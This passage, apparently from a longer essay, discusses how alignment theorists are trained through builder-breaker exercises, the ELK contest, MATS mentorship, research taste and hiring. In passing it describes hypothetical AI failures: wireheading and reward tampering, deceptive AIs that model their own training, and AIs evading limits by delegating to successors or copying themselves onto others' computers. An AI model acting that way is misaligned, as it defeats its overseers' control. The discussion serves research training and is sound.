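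Playing the game may also help with the problem that spoiled Wentworth's conjecture workshop, where participants wrote definitions but didn't claim that anything followed from them. In builder-breaker, a definition comes with a claim, because it has to help show that the plan is safe.

Demski's model of how to do this is the *quantilizer*, an AI that rates the actions a person might take and picks at random from, say, the top 1%, instead of always taking the one it rates highest. The more likely the person is to take an action, the more likely the AI is to pick it. Suppose one in a million of the person's actions would cause a catastrophe. Even if all of these are in the top 1%, the AI has only a one in 10,000 chance of picking one, so it is at most 100 times as likely as the person to cause a catastrophe. The argument works for almost any definition of catastrophe. If the developers narrow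 the choice to the top 0.01%, the AI's chance of causing a catastrophe could be as high as one in 100.

A quantilizer's guarantee fails if the AI optimises too hard, so a quantilizer doesn't give us what Wentworth calls a True Name. A True Name is a concept that holds up however hard an AI optimises. Demski accepts this limit because the theory specifies how much optimisation is too much. He asks only for descriptions robust enough for the plan that uses them. This is a better target for beginners than a True Name, because the plan helps them decide when a definition is good enough.

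### Why practise on whole plans

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tsvibt told newcomers to play builder-breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. tsvibt is the forum name of a researcher who has worked on alignment for about a decade, partly at MIRI. He thinks the most important parts of the problem are so hard to explain that people who work on them struggle to get funding or jobs, so he has no particular fondness for tidy exercises. But he counts this among his few most important pieces of advice. He recommends that a beginner break five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two and break those along with some from the literature.

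He recommends that beginners mainly break full proposals for a safe and useful AGI. Someone who works only on components, such as a decision theory that keeps an AI short-sighted, won't learn about shell games, named after the street con in which the ball is always under a different shell from the one the player is looking at.

*Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) shows how an inventor can do this without meaning to, using the example of somebody defending a medieval design for a perpetual motion wheel. Weights sit further from the hub on the side going down than on the side going up, so they pull harder on the way down and the wheel should turn forever. A sceptic asks what moves the weights outwards, and the inventor says they slide out sideways, which takes almost no work. The sceptic then asks how they get back in. The inventor says a ramp at the bottom pushes them, and the sceptic points out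 that the ramp also pushes against the wheel. Each part looks fine on its own because the missing work always has to be done in another part.

An alignment scheme can have the same fault. Its proposer may call it safe because every component is too weak to do much, and useful because the whole system can transform the world. But at some point the system has to work out how to have such large effects. Unless the proposer can say where this happens, nobody can tell what the system will aim at.

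Proposers can also switch between saying that an AI gains new knowledge in training and saying that it does so in use. If the AI learns everything it needs in training, they have to explain how it could safely learn facts about situations the training process had no access to. If it learns during use, they have to explain why its aims stay the same while its understanding changes. tsvibt suggests asking when the AI does its smarter-than-human thinking, what determines the direction it pushes the world, and where the scheme relies on human judgement. He accepts that a good scheme might have no fixed answers, just as different beams can carry a building's load depending on where people put the furniture.

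Demski also recommends playing builder-breaker on the whole alignment problem for a while before choosing a part of it. The field has a list of recognised sub-problems but no plan that fits them together, so a researcher who solves one can't be confident that the solution will be useful. A commenter agreed, and had the sense that nobody had yet split alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately.

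This is awkward for teachers because ELK has the clearest rules and the best supply of worked counterexamples of any builder-breaker exercise, but it is about a component. A beginner who practices only on ELK gets better feedback but, if tsvibt is right, misses one of the main things builder-breaker practice could teach.

The wheel also shows what a good concept adds to a set of counterexamples. A reviewer of *Shell games* thought the analogy proved little about any particular alignment scheme, but noted that one deep principle can refute a huge range of designs at once. For wheels, that principle is the conservation of energy, and anyone who knows it can reject a new design without tracing the forces. Failed wheels helped physicists find the principle, since Hermann von Helmholtz's 1847 paper on it reasoned from the impossibility of perpetual motion. But this took centuries, and those who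 discovered the principle were mostly not the ones who had found faults in wheels.

### Failures that recur

To get from single failures to principles sooner, tsvibt tells researchers to generalise much further than feels safe. When a proposal fails, they should say something like "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to break that claim. He knows such claims will often be wrong, but thinks a wrong hypothesis is better than none.

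In their second game-tree session, Wentworth's participants did something similar in groups. After reading whatever most directly challenged the strategies they liked, they looked for "taut constraints", the failures that recur across proposals.

*Technical alignment game tree draft*, a researcher's rough notes to themselves, seems to contain an example of builder-breaker practice leading to deconfusion. One approach in the notes is to train an AI early on to care about honesty and other ordinary human values, and rely on it to protect those values from later changes. This may fail if the more goal-directed part of the AI's mind overrides them as its thinking becomes more efficient. Another approach relies on the AI having already learned about human values by predicting the world, so that a little training is enough to make it pursue them. This may fail if the heavy training needed for high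 capabilities replaces the goal. The approaches are quite different, but both need a goal to survive while the AI becomes more capable. What it means for a goal to survive such a change is a deconfusion question.

To notice the pattern, a player has to describe both failures in general enough terms. Garrett and colleagues mostly found criticisms that applied to a single proposal, perhaps because their proposals had little in common or because they described each failure too specifically. An AI with a five-minute limit that delegates to a successor exploits the same gap as a shop's AI that runs copies of itself on someone else's computers. A beginner who files the first under "time limits" and the second under "energy" may not see this.

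The part of builder-breaker that most resembles deconfusion is probably the search for what different failures have in common. Langosco expects players to pick up such patterns after enough rounds, but Wentworth gave the search its own session. He held that session after the week on definitions, so his participants played the game, worked on concepts, and then played again. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* describes the second game but doesn't record what Rohan thought of it or whether the week on definitions helped.

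### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game encourages people to treat one speculative danger after another as settled. He argued that they abandon simple ideas that experiments might have shown to work, and end up designing contorted schemes in a tiny corner of the solution space.

In Turner's example, an AI learns to predict and imitate, and developers then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker says that the AI may come to want the reward instead of the diamonds. Turner conjectured that the AI would start with a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then attach to the diamond concept, and once the AI was earning rewards by seeking diamonds, little would push it to care about the reward process. He accepted that this might be wrong.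 He complained that players often conclude that basic reward training won't work, instead of asking under what conditions it would. He suggested finding the concepts that guide the AI's early decisions and watching how reward training connects to them.

Demski replied that a builder can say all of this within the game. He sees a counterexample as a reason to lower one's estimate of a plan, and he thinks players who get stuck elsewhere should go back to plans they had set aside. If the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Demski admitted that he is biased against such experiments because he doubts that results from present systems will hold for much more capable ones.

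Turner then said that he was criticising the game as he remembered it from experience, and that he didn't know much about how Demski played it. This barely weakens his criticism as it applies to teaching, because beginners will learn the game as people actually play it.

ARC's worst-case standard probably makes the problem worse, since it ignores how unlikely a failure is. Demski also allows a probabilistic version, in which the builder claims only that disaster is improbable and the breaker looks for failures likely enough to matter. If a plan fails only when every coin in a set comes up tails, the players should ask how many coins there are. With ten coins the chance is one in 1,024, which may be far too high for a catastrophe, but with a billion coins they can ignore the risk. This version is less likely to rule out simple ideas. But a beginner then has to judge both whether an imagined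 failure makes sense and how likely it is, and that probability is rarely as easy to calculate as it is for coin flips.

The rest of the exchange supports Demski's argument better than anything in his post. He thought that a large enough network might contain, by chance, some part that already pursued reward, so training would have to select against it. Turner expected training to favour other parts, partly because they were simpler. Demski answered that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out AIs that model their own training would basically solve the problem of deceptive AIs for him, but that nobody had made this argument work. For example, the length of the shortest program probably wouldn't work as the measure, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data about the world may well contain a model of the world. They had started with a plan about diamonds and arrived at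 the need for a better definition of "simple". But both were experienced researchers, and beginners might have stopped at the first objection.

### Mistaking "what if" for a prediction

An AI *wireheads* when it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Breakers object that rewards can't rule this out, because an AI that wants what its trainers want and an AI that wants high ratings can both earn high ratings. The translator and the human simulator in ELK are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Demski thinks that people who read a lot of alignment research can understandably mistake this objection for a confident prediction that any AI that learns from rewards will wirehead. A breaker would also object to a scheme that depended on the AI wireheading, because it might not.

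Someone who mistakes the objection for a prediction will argue about whether AIs will want reward. A better question for a theorist is what kind of feedback could distinguish an AI that wants reward from one that doesn't. Demski credits Everitt and colleagues with significant progress on this question. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in, and if it tampers with the signal, it still receives high reward, so its experience can't teach it that tampering is bad. If people can also rate hypothetical situations, they can describe one in which the AI tampers and give it a low rating. The breaker's next objection is that the AI might manipulate the people who do the rating.

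The researchers Turner had read seemed to him to believe that an AI either optimises the criterion its designers gave it or wants something else and kills them. That is a much stronger claim than that rewards can't rule out wireheading, so he didn't think readers were simply misunderstanding. Breakers could prevent some of this confusion by saying, with each objection, whether they expect the failure or only think that nothing in the plan prevents it.

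### Evidence of transfer

Demski, Wentworth and tsvibt didn't measure whether practising builder-breaker makes people better at deconfusion, and none of them cites a study that did. Wentworth's doubts in *MATS Models* about the lasting effect of his workshops apply here too. tsvibt says he gives his advice without evidence and that he has mentored people "with unknown success".

In the comments under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he adds that he has told about ten people to get a job and spend five hours a week on alignment research from scratch. He doesn't know whether this worked for anyone, except perhaps for a few who, like him, ended up at MIRI. He guesses that people who try it tend to adopt the opinions common where they work.

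The agreement between teachers is only slightly reassuring, because they didn't reach the exercise independently. Langosco wrote his version before noticing that Demski had already described basically the same one, and other people then told him about Wentworth's. But Demski took the game from the ELK report, and Langosco refers readers to Christiano's post on methodology.

Demski and tsvibt provide stronger evidence, because they do conceptual research themselves and still recommend the game. They can judge well whether it reveals concepts that need work, but they are less able to judge what it does for someone who hasn't yet learned which concepts are confused. Also, people who played it for months without making progress are unlikely to write advice for newcomers.

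Wentworth's autumn programme came close to testing the reverse, whether deconfusion practice improves builder-breaker play, since his participants played the game before and after a week of writing definitions. Even if their second trees were better, the improvement could have come from the lists of known obstacles they had just read. A proper test of whether builder-breaker helps with deconfusion would randomly assign newcomers to several weeks of the game or to the same number of hours reading about agency and optimisation. Everyone would then try to define an unfamiliar concept for a stated use, and judges would rate the definitions without knowing who had practised what. The test would be informative only if the judges could agree on which definitions were good.

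## Research taste, and whether mentors can pass it on

Research taste is the ability to judge, before seeing results, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. People can know a lot about alignment without having it. Garrett and colleagues knew enough to plan a project that adapted logical induction, but couldn't show Yudkowsky how it would help. Good critics can lack taste too, because breakers look for flaws in somebody else's scheme and don't need to choose, as researchers do, among the many questions nobody has tried to answer.

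Good research taste is hardest to tell apart from agreement with a mentor. Before 2018, MIRI looked for staff whose research taste closely matched its own. This meant hiring people with good taste if MIRI was right about which questions mattered, or people who would make the same mistakes if it was wrong. Nobody could have told which kind of people it had hired from how well they agreed with their colleagues.

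A newcomer who can check proofs and break schemes still has to choose what to work on. Some researchers think that very few people will ever choose well, and that teaching won't help much.

### The argument that taste is rare

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a list of the right questions, so researchers have to find them.
2. A researcher who picks a bad question may not find out for years.
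3. Practice is therefore too slow to build up judgement, and only people who already have good judgement make progress.

In a comment on his own advice to researchers, tsvibt recommends not reading very much more. He thinks the field has neither solved its problems nor stated them well, so a newcomer can't look up what they are. He writes that "you cannot read the understanding that you need", so even someone who had read everything ever written on alignment wouldn't solve it.

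Yudkowsky made a more pessimistic case in 2022. He had tried very hard to find or train a replacement for himself and thought he had failed. He didn't understand the ability to notice fatal difficulties without somebody else pointing them out, or know how to train it, though he guessed that it was related to security mindset. He listed more than 40 difficulties, but warned that reading the list and agreeing with it couldn't make anyone a core alignment researcher. He thought such a researcher would have to be able to write a list like it unprompted.

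He also doubted that anyone could buy the ability by paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each. If the ability is rare, most of them lack it. Many made their names where feedback is fast and everyone can quickly tell good results from bad, and they might not do equally great work without those conditions. They had also chosen fields where their talent would be easy to see, which may not be where the world most needed it.

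The first premise is only partly true. Lists exist, including Yudkowsky's own, and MIRI's old research guide pointed readers to a forum of open problems. A list can't easily show a reader why an item matters, and researchers disagree about which items belong on it. But a newcomer needs only one good question to start. ARC supplied one with ELK, and people sent in 197 proposals without first having to work out that the question was worth asking.

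In *MATS Models*, Wentworth suggests that builder-breaker can also help people find good questions. He thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends or on parts of the problem that matter little, and he devised his game tree exercise to reduce that wasted time. His evidence is that he, Christiano and Garrabrant all ended up working on essentially the same problem, *ontology identification* (roughly, how to match the concepts inside an AI's model of the world to the things people care about). Wentworth says Christiano reached this problem within months of adopting builder-breaker, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends.

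If that is right, some of what people usually credit to taste came from a procedure. But Christiano may have needed those years of failed approaches to use the procedure so quickly. Wentworth is also one of the three people who converged on the problem, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether it was the right one.

The second premise holds only for some mistakes. tsvibt says that people often go for years without questioning assumptions that determine what they study, and by then are too committed to change. Yet Yudkowsky needed only one question to show Garrett's team a serious weakness in their plan. Asking for a concrete example can catch a project that has no route to being useful, but it can't show which of two projects with plausible routes is better, and researchers may well need years to find that out.

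Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people can learn from other people's choices as well as their own. Yudkowsky's failure to train a successor is evidence against the methods he tried, but other methods might work. His standard also makes it almost impossible for training to succeed, because people must notice the difficulties without prompting, and teaching them to notice is a form of prompting. He does hint at a fairer test, since he was sure his analysis contained mistakes and thought that finding and fixing them took the same ability as writing it. A teacher could check whether trained people find and fix such mistakes more often than untrained people.

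### Taste in builder-breaker

Builder-breaker practice also requires taste. Researchers have to decide which scheme to spend time on, whether a counterexample rules out one version of it or the whole approach, and when to give up. Christiano, for example, knew of the translation counterexample to iterated amplification long before he saw how much it mattered.

Beginners can start builder-breaker practice with almost no research taste and acquire some as they see many schemes succeed or fail. Someone who picks a poor scheme to break has usually lost only an afternoon, and still gets practice from breaking it. A deconfusion researcher who picks a poor concept may lose a year and have little to show for it.

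Yudkowsky's point about fast feedback applies here too. Builder-breaker gives quicker feedback than any other kind of alignment theory, so a mentor who picks the people who are best at it may find people who do well when somebody corrects them every hour. Those people may not be able to work on agency for a year without correction.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what people know but can't fully put into words *tacit knowledge*. For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. If research taste is tacit, newcomers might still be able to learn it from a mentor, even though they can't learn it from a list.

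Wentworth seems to find his own taste partly tacit. He has written down the principles he uses to judge research projects, but estimates that they capture about 80% of the value, because he can't easily spell out the rest of his intuitions. The same difficulty arose in one of his workshops, where participants had to design experiments that would give them a useful way of looking at a system, rather than a yes or no answer to one question. Wentworth admits in *MATS Models* that this relied heavily on him telling each group how well its ideas met that standard.

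In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using published papers alone. The successful builders had been in contact with somebody who had already made one work. Learning from a go-between who hadn't built a laser didn't help, and even those with the right contacts sometimes failed.

This is encouraging for mentorship in general, because it shows that people can pass on skills they can't write down. It is less encouraging for deconfusion, because the teacher had to have built a working laser, and very few people have come up with a concept as successful as logical induction. The laboratories could also tell when they had learned enough by checking whether their laser worked. A student who has spent six months with a mentor has no comparable way to find out whether their taste has improved.

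Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that students pick up much of this knowledge from worked examples. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes how physicists solved new problems by seeing that they resembled old ones. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another. Christiaan Huygens saw that a real pendulum could be treated as many tiny pendulums joined together, whose shared centre of gravity can rise no higher than where it started. Daniel Bernoulli then applied the same idea to water flowing out of a tank. Students who work through such problems learn to see the resemblance without learning a rule for spotting it.

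Alignment has few worked examples of this kind. tsvibt calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to look for a solution. Teachers could borrow examples from other fields, such as semantic security in cryptography, but students who meet a concept in a textbook already know that it succeeded. To practise taste, they would have to see the choice as it looked at the time, alongside the rival ideas that failed. One of Wentworth's exercises has participants read a famous paper by Claude Shannon, Alan Turing or Albert Einstein, but they study the writing, not the choice of problem.

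### What mentors do

Mentors differ in how many decisions they leave to the trainee. The first MATS programme, which started in late 2021, gave trainees fairly few decisions. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran it as a trial, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. At the end of the six-week trial phase, each participant distilled an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, by explaining it more clearly and extending it. Hubinger chose the posts, and participants signed up for one that interested them.

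This is a sensible way to start. Trainees find out which work an experienced researcher thinks is worth understanding, and they are unlikely to waste their time, because they learn something about the field even if their extension is poor. But they mostly rely on Hubinger's taste and use their own only in deciding what to add.

Wentworth, who joined as a mentor for the second programme in summer 2022, divided his participants into teams of three. Each had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a made-up word for someone who both distils ideas and facilitates discussions. He gives several reasons in *MATS Models*:

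- There are far too many possible theories to search, so researchers need a great deal of information to rule most of them out. Experiments supply it, but without a theory they don't know what to look at. Wentworth cites the invention of the transistor, when researchers repeatedly noticed something odd, explained it, built a device based on the explanation and watched it misbehave.
- Soares told him that turning an intuition into a proof involves at most two people, and that the second should only help the first explain. A vague idea is fragile, and a helper who suggests improvements can accidentally replace it with a different one.
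- People who are strong in even two of theory, experiments and writing are hard to find.
- When more than three people work on the same thing, someone usually ends up watching.

He didn't want people to stick rigidly to their roles. For example, the theorist had to make sure the mathematics got done, but anyone could do it.

This arrangement protects a theorist's half-formed ideas, which is useful if the theorist has good taste. If the theorist has poor taste, the facilitator's instructions are not to point it out. The experimentalist may show that a theory is false but can't do much if it is true and useless. Garrett's three-person team worked under Wentworth that summer and still picked two projects that they later abandoned, so they probably needed somebody outside the team to question their choices.

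Wentworth also thought he needed much more time, estimating that it would take about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. The programme lasted three months, including three weeks of training. He would have added a lot of technical study and practice on notoriously hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture and fast ways to factor whole numbers, trying to solve them outright. He says this teaches people to look early for signs that they are on the right track, which is part of taste. But because these problems are already famous, working on them doesn't give people practice in choosing a problem.

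tsvibt leaves the most to the trainee. He suggests giving very motivated mentees advice that is firm but as abstract as possible, so that they have room to find new ways of thinking. A climbing coach who followed this method wouldn't say where to put a foot, but might tell the climber to try more moves and make them more different from each other.

He also thinks advice should still be good after passing through the "chronophone", Yudkowsky's imaginary telephone to ancient Greece, which transmits the thinking behind advice instead of the words. If a mentor tells a student to trust a particular expert on a key question, the chronophone transmits "trust somebody about this question", which tsvibt thinks is probably bad advice.

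His method is the least likely to turn trainees into copies of their mentor, but it may not work for most beginners. A newcomer who has never seen a good deconfusion project may not know what more varied attempts would look like. The method makes more sense for someone who has already distilled other people's work and broken a few dozen proposals.

### Recent advice from empirical research

The most detailed recent advice on taste comes from Neel Nanda, who mentors people in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. In the sequence that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he uses "taste" more broadly than most people do, to cover every research decision without an obvious right answer. Besides choosing a problem, this includes deciding which odd result to follow up and which experiment would settle a question.

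Nanda thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste, much as a neural network learns from data. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea. So he expects people to get better at designing experiments long before they get better at choosing projects. He also warns that they tend to feel sure of their intuitions well before those intuitions are any good.

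His main suggestion for speeding this up is to learn from a mentor's judgement. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the mentor's answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the student asks what the mentor knew or noticed, then repeats the explanation in their own words until the mentor agrees they have understood. Students can do something similar with a published paper by guessing the methods and results before reading them. They should also write down what they expect from their own projects and later check what they got wrong.

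Nanda wrote this advice for interpretability researchers and hoped it would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops, and "possibly even beyond that". Deconfusion is far from being such a science. An interpretability experiment can show that both student and mentor were wrong. Without that check, a deconfusion student who follows the advice will get plenty of practice at predicting the mentor's judgments but very little at predicting what works.

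Turner and Cloud, who also mentor through MATS, meet their scholars more often than many mentors do. Turner meets each scholar for about 45 minutes a week and has lunch with the team, and Cloud meets scholars from time to time. One former scholar says they learned to form their own opinions about alignment, turn them into hypotheses and test them. Another says they grew most by learning to think more maturely about how research leads to impact. Both describe research taste well, and Cloud went from mentee to co-mentor in a single round. But the team does empirical work, and the testimonials appear on a page that invites people to apply.

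*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that contact with a mentor is not enough. It objected that universities expect students to absorb good research judgement from their advisers "by osmosis", which already depends too much on how good the adviser is. MATS scholars have only a few months for this, compared with several years for university students. The letter asked for seminars on the philosophy and methods of science. An organiser replied that MATS already ran workshops on research strategy, and listed builder-breaker among its methods for developing originality. So at least one programme has used the game to teach something close to taste, though the reply gives no evidence that it worked.

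### What the programmes offer now

MATS once had one mentor, but for summer 2026 it planned to place about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Its initials, which once stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and theory is now one track among several.

That summer, 687 of the 2,203 applicants selected theory as an interest, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Of MATS's 126 offers, 36 (29%) went to people who had selected theory. Applicants could select several tracks, so 29% isn't the share of theory places. Since 107 of the offers went to people who had selected the empirical track, at least 17 of the 36 must have selected both, and some of them presumably went on to do experiments.

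Theory at MATS also covers much more than deconfusion. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised projects on the moral status of AI, the physics of deep learning, AI systems that prove their outputs correct, and when one learning system can justifiably trust another. It asked for mathematical maturity, clear writing and patience with problems that have yet to be stated formally.

Demski says an applicant's fit for the project is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If both were marked out of ten, an applicant with 5 and 5 would score 25, while one with 9 and 1 would score only 9. He thinks a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. This is a fair description of lacking research taste, so he evidently wants applicants to arrive with some. He meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds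 a two-hour group meeting, and he aims to settle on a topic with each of them by the second week of the ten-week programme.

ARC's fellows learn in conditions closer to those of Collins's laser builders. They work in ARC's offices in Berkeley, see a mentor for at least an hour a week and often two or three, and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. However, ARC now works on a mathematical approach to explaining what neural networks do, so the fellows aren't there to play the ELK game. Outside MATS, organisations such as Iliad and Dovetail also offer fellowships specifically in theory.

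MATS has even tried to test for taste. In summer 2026, 393 applicants to its empirical track assessed an imaginary research direction, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their grades with whether any mentor or team of mentors later put them on a ranked list of candidates:

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one mentor or team |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
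| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher taste test score about 63% of the time. A combined score for research, technical and soft skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so the taste test measured something the combined score did not.

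It is less clear that this was taste. The mentors may have used the test results when they ranked applicants, and nobody yet knows whether the high scorers went on to choose better projects. The applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a language model could probably already write answers that scored well. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* describes only one other standard test, which was in policy writing, so theory applicants had no equivalent.

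### Training or selection

MATS says it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and that 80% of its alumni now work on AI alignment, transparency or security. Hubinger's former mentees include the heads of the research organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus. In one summer cohort, 61% of scholars said at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor.

The strongest claim that a mentor passed on taste comes from Thomas Larsen, who worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and later with Soares. He says that without MATS he would have kept teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning, because he liked the mathematics, and that he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important. Afterwards he felt able to concentrate on the most important parts and on what confused him most. His account supports the claim, but it is a testimonial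 on the programme's home page. Larsen continued his project at MIRI, then left to found a policy organisation and now works on AI forecasting, so he has no long record of theoretical work to check it against.

None of these outcomes separates the effect of MATS's teaching from the effect of its selection. In summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7% of applicants, and people admitted to such a selective program would often have done well anyway. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of scholars said they might otherwise have spent that winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. Scholars could give more than one answer, but a good number of them evidently already meant to work on alignment.

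In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni mentioned improved research or technical skill 32 times, more than any other benefit. But they also mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. The last three help someone get a job even if their judgement hasn't improved. People who had done well were probably more likely to answer the survey.

Mentors' ratings don't settle the matter either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. This is weak evidence that most of what matters happens during the programme. Each analysis included only 55 to 67 people, and with 57 people, even five random features would be expected to account for about 9% of the variation. The data also leaves out everyone MATS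 rejected. If a basketball team admits only very tall people, height may say little about which of them plays best, even though it matters in basketball.

According to MATS (2026), the average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though the selection process changed. Fellows may have been equally good each time, or mentors may rate them against the fellows they are used to. MATS once asked mentors to rate research taste directly, but left the results out of its published report for brevity.

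MATS could make a better comparison using its summer 2026 applicants. Mentors ranked 75 people who had selected theory, and 39 of them were waitlisted instead of getting an offer. MATS could follow both groups for several years and have outside judges assess their choice of projects without knowing who had taken part. Because the waitlisted applicants had generally ranked lower, choosing at random among applicants whom mentors rated about equally would make the comparison fairer. Groups this small would reveal only a large effect, but even that would be more evidence than anyone has now.

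### Learning to please the mentor

A trainee has good reasons to agree with a mentor. Applicants to the summer 2022 programme had to answer selection questions specific to each mentor (*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, 2022), so mentors could favour people who already thought as they did. A mentor's reference can later help the trainee get a job. tsvibt tells researchers to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. A trainee may also hope an idea is good because the mentor likes it, and this is harder to notice because it feels like learning.

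Mentors may find it hard to notice too. They rated MATS fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings. Fellows who are strong in one of these areas may really be strong in the others. But if a mentor's overall impression affects every rating, a fellow who shares the mentor's outlook may also seem more skilled.

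Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mentor judges whether each of 20 projects will be worthwhile and is right about 14. One student has learned to predict the mentor's judgements perfectly, so is also right about 14. A second student disagrees with the mentor about six projects and is right about five of them. They agree about the other 14 and are right about 13, so the second student is right about 18 in all. If the students are marked on how often they agree with the mentor, the first gets 100% and the second gets 70%.

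Nanda's exercise could help catch this if students wrote down their own judgement as well as their prediction of the mentor's before hearing the mentor's opinion. They would also keep a record of every disagreement. Once it becomes clear who was right, the disagreements would show whether the student has learned something the mentor didn't know. Finding out who was right might take a week for a builder-breaker counterexample, but for a new concept it could easily take longer than the fellowship, so somebody would have to keep the record and go back to it years later.

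## Hiring, and how many people theory work can absorb

A mentor can watch a trainee work for months before deciding whether they would make a good colleague. A very small organisation can do this for only a few people, so it needs a quicker way to choose them. Christiano and Xu were the only research staff when they announced ARC's early 2022 hiring round, and they hoped to hire one or two more. They were open to people with no research background, and were most interested in hearing from people excited by the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in the ELK report.

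### The ELK contest as a job test

Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote that the ELK contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky urged people to try the contest, though he warned that most would find it slow and confusing and spend more than half their time working out the rules.

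He tried it himself, with almost no formal technical education, though he had often talked to Christiano about AI. He spent his first 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about counterexamples, rereading the difficult parts and sending ARC rough ideas for comment. After another 10 to 15 hours he had the proposals that ARC judged worth $15,000. He didn't consider them substantive progress on alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it.

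This is encouraging for beginners, but it makes the contest less useful to employers. A winning entry shows that its author understood a hard problem and could get past the known counterexamples. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a better approach after the contest.

Someone at ARC, apparently Xu (the writer mentions Christiano by name, and ARC had no other researchers), described how an entrant's speed might indicate their fit for alignment research. He would consider someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment a "pretty good fit" for the field if they came up with a decent proposal in about 30 hours: ten for the report, ten for clearing up confusions and ten for the proposal. Someone who had already thought about alignment a lot might be a pretty good researcher if they managed it in two to eight hours. He expected many existing researchers to need less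 than one hour. He had needed about an hour himself, after perhaps five hours getting to know the report, and Christiano then had to clarify the result.

He warned that failing to produce a proposal quickly doesn't rule someone out as a good researcher, even though succeeding may be a good sign. People who are good at deconfusion seem especially likely to fail a timed test, because they may spend the 30 hours worrying about what it means for a model to "know" something. The contest also couldn't assess people who never entered. One machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours, suspected that anything so easy must be wrong, and didn't feel comfortable submitting them for fear of wasting ARC's time. ARC replied that it wanted to see them.

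### What a pass tells an employer

Good theorists are probably rare among entrants, so even a fairly accurate test will pass more unsuitable people than suitable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 2,000 entrants would make good theorists. The test passes 80% of these and 15% of everyone else:

| | Would make good theorists | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80 | 285 | 365 |
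| Fail | 20 | 1,615 | 1,635 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 365 people who pass, or about 22%, would make good theorists. This is over four times the rate among all entrants, so the test is worth running, but if an employer hired everyone who passed, nearly four out of five hires would be mistakes. The test would also have turned away 20 people who would make good theorists.

The employer would improve the test more by passing fewer unsuitable candidates than by passing more good ones. If the test passed 95% of good candidates instead of 80%, the share of good people among those who pass would rise only to 25%. If it instead passed 7.5% of unsuitable candidates, half the current rate, the share would rise to 36%. A contest judge who is generous to promising but flawed entries is therefore a poor substitute for an interviewer, although that generosity may be right for encouraging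 beginners.

At least one winner of the ELK contest, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC as a researcher, and he is now its vice president of research. In the first round, ARC awarded him $10,000 for his own proposal and another $5,000 for one he wrote with Holly Mandel. Nobody seems to have published a full count of entrants who joined. Hilton had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, and Christiano used to run the language model alignment team there, so ARC might well have found him without the contest.

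ARC has since come to rely on a longer test, a visit of one to three months. It expects to hire a third to a half of the visitors. A visit lets ARC see how someone responds when an idea fails, which a contest entry can't show, but it takes up far more of the researchers' time. People hired directly need a track record that others can judge, which a newcomer who has spent a year on an unfinished concept will struggle to provide. ARC paused all hiring in April 2025.

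### MIRI's search for engineers

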